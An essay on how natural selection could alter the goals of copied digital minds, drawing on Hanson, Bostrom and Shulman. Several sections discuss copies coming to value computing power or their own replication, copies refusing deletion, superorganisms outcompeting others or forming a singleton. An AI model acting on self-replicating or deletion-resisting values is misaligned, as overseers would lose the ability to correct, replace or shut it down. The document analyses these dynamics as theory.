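# Natural selection among copied digital minds as a threat to their shared goals

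## What natural selection needs, and how digital minds could supply it

Digital minds are minds that run as software on computers, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems and uploads, which are emulations of particular human brains. Because computers can copy software easily, a society of digital minds could consist mostly of copies, perhaps billions, that descend from a few originals and start with the same aims. Whether those aims would last depends partly on evolution. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine?* that the novelist Samuel Butler speculated about evolving machines in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The argument about copied minds goes back at least to *If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson.

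A copy, or instance, is a running mind started from a stored version. Two copies are identical only at the moment of copying, because each then has its own experiences. A lineage is a version and all the copies that descend from it.

A million copies of one AI system could all work to rid the world of malaria, and a smaller case of this kind already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the agents shared intermediate findings, reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. The attempts at a proof evolved over those four days, because the agents tried many lines of attack and built on the promising ones. The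 agents' aims could have evolved only if the agents had produced descendants.

If the malaria project ran for a thousand rounds of copying, what would have to happen for the last generation to want something different from the first?

Suppose one of the million copies spends its days bargaining for computing power and comes to value it a little for its own sake. If the project's operators restart every copy from the original file each morning, the change is gone by the next day. If they make new copies from this one, those copies inherit the change. Even then, there is no particular reason for it to spread unless it affects how often a mind is copied. Perhaps the minds that value computing power bring in more of it, and the project uses the extra power to run more copies of them. After enough rounds, most of the million could care about computing power first and malaria second, though no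 person or mind planned that outcome.

### Lewontin's conditions

The steps of that story match three principles that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls these principles perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject.

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
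2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Fitness here means the expected number of further copies that a variant leaves in a given environment, not its strength or merit. Heritable variation is variation that passes to new copies, and selection is the change in a population that follows when some variants leave more copies, or last longer, than others. Boudry and Friederich note that Lewontin later restated the conditions for natural selection as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so removing any one of them stops the process. An operator who wants to protect the malaria goal can therefore target any of the three conditions.

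None of the conditions requires genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether the resemblance between parent and offspring came from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture. He also described a laboratory system with no organisms in it. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made copies, with occasional mistakes. When a chemical that slows the copying was present, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and one mutant every 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that started level with the original would outnumber it by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant would gain nothing, so whether it is fitter depends on the environment.

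Natural selection also doesn't require scarcity, so plentiful hardware alone wouldn't prevent it among digital minds. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, the other doesn't disappear, but it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the population. A variant also doesn't need to want copies of itself in order to spread. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, observe that AI systems can become more common because their behaviour happens to support replication, for instance by earning revenue that pays for more instances.

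Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether software can meet the conditions in practice, using very small language models. When prompted, each model produces a string of code, and running that code trains a new model to produce the same string. The string serves as a genome, and errors in copying it are the mutations. Hintze followed the first lineage for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each parent, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest carried mutations, all of them fatal, because almost any change to a working program breaks it. He then added about a thousand bytes of comments, text that a computer skips when it runs a program. In one mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had turned into "evs.", and all 20 of its children carried the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. In further experiments, selection improved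 the models.

A misspelled comment is very different from a goal, and these models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Hintze judges it technically and economically infeasible, for now, for a large language model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. His experiments do show that evolution can occur in systems made of silicon and code.

### How copying a mind differs from having a child

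Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. When cells copy DNA, they make about one error per 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair lower the final rate in cells with a nucleus to one in ten billion or less. A computer can copy a file with no errors, so Hintze concludes that an AI that spreads by copying its own file replicates but cannot evolve. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation, so they spread but do not evolve.

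Exact copying works against selection, but most other features of digital copying favour it. Hanson expected the number of uploads to grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided someone paid. A new copy begins as a trained adult and can start work at once. For AI systems, Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. At three months to a year per cycle, that gives between 25 and 120 AI generations per human generation.

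Copying is also asexual. Human parents each pass on half of their genes, and their children pick up values from many other people too. A copied mind receives everything its parent had, including its goals, so Hanson thought values would pass from parent to copy far more reliably than in human families. This is less true of AI systems when developers borrow improvements from each other. Lines of descent then mix, which Boudry and Friederich argue somewhat weakens selection.

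A digital mind can pass on what it has learned, and this is the difference that bears most directly on goals. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, a population with purely Darwinian inheritance adapts only as individuals born with the right behaviour multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. With Lamarckian inheritance, individuals improve by learning and pass the improvement on, so the population doesn't have to wait for those rare individuals to multiply.

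Copying also passes on changes in goals that a mind acquires during its life. A woman who converts to a new cause at forty cannot pass on the conversion through her genes, but if she were an upload, a copy made at forty-one would share it. Exact copying preserves whichever goal is in the file, original or altered, so it matters a great deal which file the operators copy. Goals can also change through design. Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas AI systems that design their own successors could produce descendants with little in common with their parents after a single generation.

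### Uploads, AI models, superorganisms and singletons

In Hanson's description, engineers would make an upload by identifying each small unit of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, with its state and connections, and running a model of all the units together. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it. The upload should act like the original person. Hanson later called such minds "ems", short for emulations. An upload would start with a full set of human motives, quite possibly including a strong wish not to be switched off, and its memories would change as soon as it started running.

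An AI model is a file of numbers produced by training. A company can run thousands of instances from the same file, which in present systems usually doesn't change while they run. Lasting differences arise mainly when developers train a new version. Lo and Zhao therefore use slightly different definitions from the ones above. They define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a lineage as the set of instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family.

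Groups of copies vary in cohesion. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. For example, a member might work for an hour and then accept deletion to free its hardware for a fresh copy. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the idea to AI programs and compared such groups to social insects.

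A singleton is a political condition that doesn't require copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. A singleton need not be a superorganism, because its inhabitants can pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A superorganism may also be one competitor among many rather than a singleton.

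### Unity and the ways of losing it

A population of copies has unity when its members share a goal and keep sharing it as they multiply. They don't have to be identical, and they can disagree about other things, but the goal has to be about the same thing for all of them. A million copies that each want "my own survival" have the same motive but don't share a goal, because each wants a different individual to survive. Shulman allows for an upload who cares about her own future selves, including copies made from her, but not about copies that share only an ancestor with her.

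Unity can fail because individual minds change. Value drift is any change over time in what a mind or a lineage aims at, and it can happen in a single mind without copying. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat such drift as a danger internal to an AI system and compare it to the way people gain and lose goals over a lifetime. They discuss natural selection among AIs in a separate chapter, on competition. Drift breaks unity when the minds' goals move apart. If all the malaria minds drifted in the same direction, they would still be united, though around something other than malaria.

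Selection can end a population's commitment to a shared goal without any mind changing its goal. Suppose 999,000 copies want to end malaria, 1,000 want computing power, and every mind and its copies keep their original goal permanently. If those 1,000 are copied at a higher rate than the rest, their descendants will eventually become the majority, yet checking each mind for changes would find nothing. Selection also interacts with value drift, because drift in individual minds is an obvious source of the variation that selection needs, provided that someone copies the minds that have drifted.

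Open conflict is a third, more abrupt way for copies to lose unity. Copies that agree on ending malaria may disagree about how to do it, fight over the budget, and split into factions that want to defeat each other more than they want to end malaria. Hanson thought some families of copies might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. But minds whose goals diverged long ago could still live peacefully under a singleton's laws, so peace among copies doesn't prove that they share the same goals.

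### Selection and luck

A rival goal can also become more common by chance. Suppose a fire destroys a data centre that houses half of the malaria minds and none of the thousand minds with the rival goal. The rival goal's share of the population roughly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the goal didn't affect which minds survived. This is called random drift. It differs from value drift, which can happen inside one mind, because random drift is a change in how common a variant is in a population. Fitness is defined as an expected number of copies in order to exclude luck, so surviving the fire doesn't make a mind any fitter.

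One way to tell selection from random drift is to run the same history many times. Selection pushes a population in the same direction in most runs, while drift takes it in different directions. Biologists can seldom do this cleanly, but anyone with a saved state of a digital population could restart it from exactly the same point. A related tool from evolutionary biology is the Price equation, which Harris derives in reviewing the standard biological model. It splits change into the part that comes from unequal copying and the part that arises between parent and offspring.

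In a large population, the luck of individual copies mostly averages out. A million digital minds may be less protected from chance than a million animals would be, because instances of a lineage share files and infrastructure and can fail together, as Lo and Zhao stress. A shared goal that has no effect on copying could also be lost. In Hintze's lineages, the parts of the genome under selection adapted and the rest drifted. Such a goal could drift too, without selection favoring any particular replacement.

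Writers who accept all of this still disagree about what would happen to the million copies. Hanson introduced the view, which Bostrom shares, that selection will reshape what digital minds want unless a single power prevents it. Shulman argues that exact copying makes unity easier, because a group can keep returning to a stored mind whose loyalties it knows. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls copying, as do the scientists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Evolvable AI*.

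## The view that selection will reshape what digital minds want

Hanson reached his forecast about values by reasoning about the labour market. In his 1994 essay he supposed that engineers would emulate a brain before anyone could write software with human-level intelligence. Human skills would then still earn good wages, and an uploaded worker could supply more of them by copying herself. Instead, AI models began doing skilled work before anyone had uploaded a person. The argument still holds fairly well, because it requires only that the workers be software, but it is easiest to follow in its original form.

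### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether the world contains more minds like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, her job and her possessions, so the copy will start with only her skills. She might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can buy its own hardware with a loan, repay it from its earnings and still be glad to exist.

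She may also have feelings about the copies themselves, since they are company but compete for her work. All these considerations determine the minimum expected income at which she would still make another copy, and she keeps copying herself while expected income is above it. Each additional lawyer lowers what lawyers can charge. Colleagues with higher minimums stop copying themselves earlier, but wages keep falling because she continues.

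Suppose 97 of 100 uploaded lawyers refuse to make copies that would earn less than $50,000 a year, and the other three will make copies that earn $5,000. Although almost all the lawyers prefer high wages, the wage ends up near $5,000 and most working lawyers are copies of those three. The other 97 lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before. The wage might not fall this far if only one lawyer accepted $5,000, because a single family of copies with no rivals could keep its wage up by limiting its numbers. Hanson expected some families to centralise their decisions about copying for that reason.

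He also expected wages to fall unevenly. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Members of a large family of copies think alike, which is a handicap in creative work but perhaps an advantage in contract law, where clients value predictability.

In Shulman's version of the argument, the price of hardware limits copying. As long as an emulation can earn more than it costs to rent the computer it runs on, someone can profit by starting another, so copying continues until rising rents meet falling wages. A lineage that is only slightly more productive can then outbid the others for computers, and those that live on their wages can no longer afford to run.

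### From low wages to different values

In the argument so far, selection has changed the mix of minds without changing what any individual mind wants. Hanson asked whether the growth in numbers might stop early because almost no capable upload thought further copies worth making. He agreed that it would if typical values stayed as they are, since few productive people today would work for bare subsistence. But he argued that typical values would change, because each fall in the wage removes some minds from the group still willing to make copies, and the population comes to consist of those who value life even when it is hard.

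A weaker version of this argument applies to ordinary families. Hanson notes that the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century, and that one might worry that such minorities will eventually dominate the population. But human generations are so long that the economy transforms before selection has much effect, a delay that uploads would remove.

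Evolution would have a fast phase, then a slower one. In the fast phase, the market selects among people who already differ, and the values of a few unusual founders come to dominate. Further change then depends on minds altering as they age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Hanson thought investors could speed up both phases. Lenders want to be repaid, so they would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values. Someone might also try the software equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on a mind, restarting from the same saved state until it worked. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

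The fast phase requires founders who differ. A civilization descended from a single mind, such as the malaria project's, starts without that variety, so Hanson's fastest mechanism doesn't apply and the speed of selection depends on how quickly copies come to differ. His argument also doesn't imply that the winners' other goals are related to work. If one of the three cheap lawyers cares deeply about malaria, her success spreads that concern along with her willingness to work for $5,000.

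### What the successful minds would be like

Hanson predicted that, because money buys copies, selection over many generations should favour the values that bring a lineage the greatest long-run financial return, counting its investments in copies, skills and leisure. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of total wealth and population. Those who copy recklessly because they like having many of themselves around would become numerous for a while, but they would eventually lose out too.

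The successful minds would therefore not be as poor as possible. They would rest when rest made them more productive, and give up only the "frills" that cost more than they earned. The desire to raise children might be the hardest human value to change, but selection would also work against it, since a child is a poor investment when a trained adult can be copied at once.

Hanson returned to the subject later in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book. He added that poor uploads need not be miserable. They might work long hours, but without hunger, cold or sickness, and in surroundings that would look luxurious to us. Another participant objected that minds indifferent to luxury would outcompete minds distracted by it. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting but maintained that they could still be luxurious.

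Hanson expected attitudes to death to change more. A copy might be offered a venture that would pay very well but would probably fail, leaving the copy without money and "evicted" from its hardware. Many people would refuse. Others would regard eviction as not much worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much, since they would lose only their experiences since the last copying. He expected selection to favour the second attitude.

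Selection should favour individual copies that accept a high risk of deletion, and lineages that spread this risk across independent ventures. Suppose making a copy uses 1 unit of resources, and its venture has a one in ten chance of returning 20 units and otherwise returns nothing. A lineage that sends 1,000 copies on independent ventures of this kind spends 1,000 units and can expect to get back about 2,000, even though about 900 of the copies fail. If all 1,000 ventures depend on the same event, the average return is the same, but the lineage has a nine in ten chance of losing everything it spent.

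Hanson writes in a footnote that evolved values would be roughly risk-neutral over the long term and roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods. On a logarithmic scale, halving a fortune is as bad as doubling it is good. A lineage whose wealth doubles in half of all periods and halves in the rest ends up about where it began, even though its average return per period is 25%.

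### Bostrom's fear

Bostrom followed the same mechanism further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). According to Shulman, Bostrom warned that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. The bioethicist James Hughes describes two ways this could happen in his closing remarks to *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). In one, minds hand over more and more of their knowledge, memory and personality to outside services, until only a shallow "executive module" is left. In the other, which Bostrom called "all work and no fun", agents that drop everything that gives life meaning outcompete those that keep it.

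The traits at risk are those that use time or money without raising wages. *Economic consequences of AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, describes them as what Bostrom called flamboyant displays, or culture more generally. A person who jokes with colleagues and goes to concerts spends time that a mind without those interests would spend earning. At subsistence wages, that person can't afford to earn less.

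According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that evolution doesn't imply progress. Although evolution produced humour and pleasure, good things that evolved in one environment may not survive selection in another. Happiness might last if happy minds work harder, for example, and selection could produce minds that enjoy working all the time. He worries more about consciousness. If conscious minds are not the most effective wage earners, unconscious ones may replace them, and Earth could then have an advanced civilization with nobody to benefit from it.

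Bostrom's remedy was a singleton. In Hughes's account, Bostrom considered banning the technologies involved but thought the loss of their benefits would be too great. A singleton could keep competition but change what it rewards, by discouraging some trends and encouraging others. Even a moral code could serve as a singleton if everyone followed it. A singleton has to cover the whole world, because a country that protected leisure on its own would fall behind. According to Shulman, if an emulation economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed more productive kinds of mind could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power.

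### Where Hanson and Bostrom part

Hughes and Hanson disagree little about the mechanism. When Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia", Hanson answered that he had mainly been forecasting. He argued that cheap copying would lead to low wages and selection whether anyone liked them or not, and that the only way to avoid selection among uploads would be to severely limit how many copies each could make.

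Hanson illustrated the difficulty of enforcing a minimum wage for uploads with the example of a businessman called John Smith, who needs 10,000 workers. Running an upload costs $1 a year in hardware, but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Hiring the workers legally would cost Smith $1,000,000 a year. He can instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. Stopping him might require checking every computer that can run an upload efficiently, and no country could be allowed to offer an exemption. Hanson concluded that this would require global governance, which is close to Bostrom's condition.

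They disagree about how bad the result would be. Hanson leaned towards the view that creating a creature whose life is worth living is good, so he saw the vast number of lives that a limit on copying would prevent as a reason against the limit, though not a decisive one. He also distrusts people's first reaction to such a future, since foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial culture. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he advises people to study the lives of their likely descendants in some detail before disowning them. He allows that someone who has done so may still be right to object.

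A good part of the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom is about which traits competition would leave in place, rather than about ethics. Hanson defends his future by counting the lives worth living in it. By that measure Bostrom's worst case would have no value, because no one would be there to live them. The two are also partly describing different periods. Hanson's uploads are still recognisably human, and he thought it very hard to project beyond the point where engineers could redesign minds substantially. Bostrom is most concerned about what happens after that point. It is therefore consistent to believe that the first century of uploads would be full of hard-working people who are glad to be alive, and that their successors might not be people in any sense that matters.

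### Goals that spread without anyone intending it

The lawyer's values spread because they affected how many copies people made of her. She didn't set out to change what the population wants. She was neutral about having copies, and her lenders only wanted their money back. Wages are just one way that values can affect copying.

Let a share p of a population hold goal A. Each of these minds leaves an average of a copies per round of copying, all other minds leave b, and copies inherit their goals. After one round, the share holding goal A is

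pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is larger than p whenever a is larger than b. The formula does not depend on the content of the goal. Accepting low pay, facing deletion calmly or pleasing whoever pays for the hardware could each raise a. In this sense, a goal that makes its own copying more likely will spread in any population of copies.

Put that way, the argument is close to a truism. It matters only if the goals of digital minds affect which minds get copied, and there is a good reason to doubt that they do.

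### The reply from copying as a means

A mind that wants to end malaria has its own reason to make copies, because more copies can do more work on malaria. So does a mind that wants to prove theorems or build cathedrals. If every patient mind multiplies as fast as it can and leaves its real purpose for later, then minds with different goals multiply at the same rate, and selection doesn't favor one goal over another.

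The most detailed version is Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), which describes two civilizations that start to settle an empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, even though the Locusts devote no resources to happiness, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at close to full speed and turn to happiness once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

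Until the Eudaimonians act on their goal, it only adds to the data their probes carry. A self-copying probe must already carry an AI, star maps and vast technical knowledge, and an instruction about what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to that data. Because the data is a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts covered ten billion light-years, far less than the random variation from things like meteorite impacts and the spacing of stars.

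A difference of even a trillionth would be decisive if the competition went on forever. Shulman replies that the universe's expansion leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so there isn't enough time for such small differences to add up through selection. He also expects copying errors to matter little, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct mistakes.

Hanson replied in the comments that the strategy works for those who can hold back until the frontier has moved too far ahead for their resources to matter, but that holding back takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

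The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) discusses a more general form of the same idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that people with comparable resources and AI that serves them could use any strategy that an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future. They could decide later what to do with that influence. Whether the assumption holds depends on the goals in question.

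### When the reply fails

Selection most plainly disfavors goals that require spending resources along the way. Suppose one lineage reinvests everything and grows by 10% per round, while an otherwise identical lineage spends a tenth of its gains on its goal and grows by 9%. If the population began evenly divided, the second lineage still makes up 39% of it after 50 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the first outnumbers it by about 9,000 to one. The Eudaimonians avoid this problem because they value happiness ten billion years from now as much as happiness today. The malaria minds can't wait, because people die of malaria while they reinvest. However, they have the advantage that their goal can be finished. If they end malaria by round 50, it hardly matters to them who is in the majority at round 1,000.

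Other goals rule out copying, or the most profitable ways of doing it. Hanson's shy copiers have such goals, as does anyone who refuses to create minds that will soon face deletion. Loyalty to any goal can also be a disadvantage if a mind takes great care to keep that goal intact. Shulman points out that some changes to an emulation's software might make it more productive while increasing the risk of insanity or changed values, and that competition could force everyone to adopt them. A mind devoted to ending malaria has good reason to refuse such changes, so it could lose out to a rival that doesn't care what its descendants want.

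The reply also works only for minds that care about something beyond themselves. An upload who wants only her own comfort gains nothing from a copy unless it sends her money. Even among minds that do care about the future, selection would still favour the patient ones, so the reply holds only for long-run goals.

In Shulman's story, the Eudaimonians know to stop multiplying when they run out of reachable galaxies. An economy on Earth has no such obvious stopping point. The first lineage to start spending falls behind those that continue to invest, and may then need protection from them. When a reader raised the problem of defending captured star systems, Shulman answered partly that interstellar distances are very large. Minds that share a planet, a power grid and a market would instead need secure property rights and someone strong enough to enforce them.

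Even if every condition holds, selection that favors no goal over another does nothing to preserve the original one. Suppose that a few malaria minds, after many rounds of copying as a means, come to value copying for its own sake. While every mind is still multiplying, these few behave like the rest, so they don't spread faster, but nothing weeds them out either. When the time comes to stop, the loyal copies start using their resources for the original goal, while the others keep multiplying. Error correction wouldn't catch these minds, because it protects stored files and they changed through learning.

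## The view that exact copying makes unity easier

In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of digital minds that keep their values fixed. These groups would delete working members before they change much and replace them with fresh copies of a stored mind. Hanson and Bostrom, by contrast, expected competition to change what digital minds value.

### Copying a mind at its best

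People work much less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when they are asleep. An upload's employer could save her state regularly and find out when she works best. Suppose Hanson's contract lawyer is sharpest at ten on a Tuesday morning. Whenever a client sends a short question, the firm starts a copy from the state saved then, takes its answer and deletes the copy to free the hardware for the next one. For a longer case, one copy first reads all the documents. The firm saves that copy and starts hundreds more from it, each handling a small part of the work.

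Shulman thought this procedure might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of uploads, Hanson (2016) estimates the saving at a factor of two or three and expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. But whatever these copies learn from a task disappears with them.

Training could bring larger gains, because they accumulate. A group could put a million copies of one mind through different courses, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most such alterations to damage the mind and a few to improve it. Some improvements would work only on the mind in which the group discovered them, so a lineage willing to experiment on itself would gain an advantage that its rivals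 couldn't simply copy.

### Copies that accept deletion

These methods require enormous numbers of copies to accept deletion, and a copy that cared mainly about itself would rather escape. Shulman answers that every copy starts with the motives of the stored mind it was made from, so a group can learn about all the copies by testing a few very thoroughly. It can stage situations that tempt those few to be disloyal and watch their software directly while they decide. The group could vet a million copied workers with the effort an employer spends interviewing one human applicant.

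A copy's values may change after testing, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time. A later section covers how to engineer these resets.

Shulman thought that some people alive today already have attitudes that would let their copies accept deletion. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future person, rather than being the same individual. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. The survey question concerned a person's own successor, though, whereas a copy that accepts deletion often makes room for something more like a twin. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. Shulman suggested that a soldier who would die once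 for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

Even a selfish founder could have reason to create a loyal group. Suppose an upload called A cares only about her own future selves and makes two copies, B and C. She cares equally about both, so she wants B to help C whenever C gains more than B loses. But if B and C are each as selfish as she is, they won't help each other at their own expense. So A has a reason to use training or other psychological methods to make her copies care about each other.

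### Why competition would favour such groups

A group that gets more work out of each computer can pay more for computers, so at subsistence wages it would price self-concerned uploads out of the market. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily make up most of the population of an unregulated economy.

Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from improving minds. If someone develops a better worker and it copies itself freely, the wage for its work soon falls to subsistence and the developer earns little. Patents might help, but labour would be a much larger part of business costs than software is today, so there would be a strong temptation to make illegal copies. A superorganism could limit its own numbers without going to court, because its members want it to prosper. It could then spend the profits on further experiments.

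Selection can act on groups only if new groups resemble the ones they came from, which is mostly not true of companies. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay on companies staffed entirely by AI, quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that outstanding corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, and people can't be copied. A firm of AIs could copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Groups of digital minds could therefore evolve much more effectively than companies do now.

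Shulman thought a country that allowed superorganisms might outgrow the others and also be more willing to fight. He imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever struck first would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could replace its dead with copies once it had built new hardware, partly from what it captured, so Shulman considered the loss no worse for it than the routine deletion of copies.

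That comparison is a little too generous, because everyday deletion leaves the hardware intact. An economy that doubles every three weeks takes about ten weeks to recover from a 90% loss. Minds that want to end malaria would care about a ten-week delay, but they might accept it to remove a rival permanently, and the threat of retaliation would deter them far less than it deters people.

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some global authority controlled evolution. He thought superorganisms would also make such an authority, or singleton, easier to create, since copies of a tested mind could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with the same loyalties, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. Rival superorganisms could also combine, using joint teams to inspect each other. A singleton could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent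 tyranny, and he thought that making one easier to create reduced the danger of endless competition but increased the danger of a singleton with bad values.

Selection between groups can therefore produce unity within each group, but it doesn't determine which goals the group shares. The malaria minds might stay completely united and still lose to an equally united lineage with different goals. For this reason, Shulman suggested carefully shaping the character of the first emulations through selection, testing and cultivation, so that any groups that formed later would start from more humane values.

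### Hamilton's rule among copies

Evolutionary biology has a standard result about when self-sacrifice spreads, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1963 and 1964. As Frank (2013) states it, altruistic behaviour increases when

rB − C > 0.

C is the fitness cost to the helper, B is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is 1 between exact copies, one half between full siblings and zero between strangers.

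Suppose a tired copy can expect to leave two further copies if it keeps its hardware (C = 2). If it accepts deletion, a fresh copy takes over the hardware and can expect to leave three (B = 3). Between exact copies, r = 1 and rB − C is 3 − 2 = 1, so a heritable willingness to accept deletion spreads. Between siblings, r = 0.5 and rB − C is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it dies out. For exact copies, Hamilton's rule reduces to B > C, so selection favours any sacrifice that gains the lineage more copies than it loses.

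The rule implies only that lineages whose members help each other will tend to grow faster, not that identical minds will like each other.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule in simulated robots that pushed food items towards a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or share it among the seven other members of its group, and 33 genes determined its behaviour. Each population had 200 groups of eight and went through 500 generations of selection. The researchers tried five levels of relatedness, from unrelated robots to clones, and five ratios of cost to benefit, with 20 separate populations for each combination. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than the cost divided by the benefit. For clones, whose relatedness is 1, that means whenever the benefit exceeded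 the cost. Unrelated robots hardly shared, even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit.

These robots had far simpler minds than any upload, and the experimenters set the costs and benefits themselves. But the rule's predictions were correct even though many mutations had large effects and genes interacted in complicated ways. Biologists had advised caution in using the rule under those conditions.

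### Only what the copies still share

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule concerns the heritable trait that selection acts on, so two minds can be nearly identical and still be unrelated with respect to that trait. If the malaria mind that came to value computing power for its own sake accepts deletion, the fresh copy that replaces it comes from the stored mind and doesn't have the new value. The sacrifice does nothing to spread that value, so r for the value is about zero, and rB − C in the example above falls from 1 to −2. If someone is willing to copy minds that refuse deletion, selection will favour new values that lead a mind to refuse.

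*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) reports an experiment close to this case. Simulated robots foraged in pairs and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot came free five times faster if its partner stayed beside it, but the partner lost foraging time. Helping evolved when every robot was paired with a clone of itself, and the best robots helped at about four times the rate expected by chance. Robots with random partners evolved to avoid helping.

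André and Nolfi then filled ten populations with copies of a robot that they had bred to help any partner in need. They let mutations accumulate and paired the robots at random. Selection quickly reduced helping in all ten populations. Common ancestry didn't preserve helping once the descendants differed and no longer worked with their own clones.

The speed of that decline is no guide to digital minds, because each new robot carried around 15 mutations and a computer can copy a file with none. But the contrast between the two set-ups supports Shulman's insistence on replacement. Loyalty among copies lasts if each generation is copied directly from a common source, but selection can undermine it if the group copies members that have already diverged.

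### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson replied in October 2011 with a blog post called *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that shared values make coordination easier, but doubted that the effect is large and thought such values could take a lot of effort to maintain. People who want the same thing can still coordinate badly. For example, a million copied minds with the same goal of fighting malaria could all send medicine to the same village.

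He argued that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman attributed to superorganisms. Farmers have long lived with the risk of starving if their land didn't produce enough food, and they did so without devotion to a larger group. An upload could agree, before she is copied, that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Selection would then favour people who accept such terms peacefully, which requires much less of them than loyalty to a superorganism. Uploads would need property law anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other people's copies, and applying it among copies of one person would then take little extra effort.

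This objection weakens Shulman's mechanism more than Hanson's others do, because it shrinks the advantage that competition is supposed to select for. A client gets the same hour of excellent work whether the lawyer accepts deletion under a contract or out of loyalty. The short-lived workers in *The Age of Em* accept deletion on the scale that Shulman described, without forming superorganisms.

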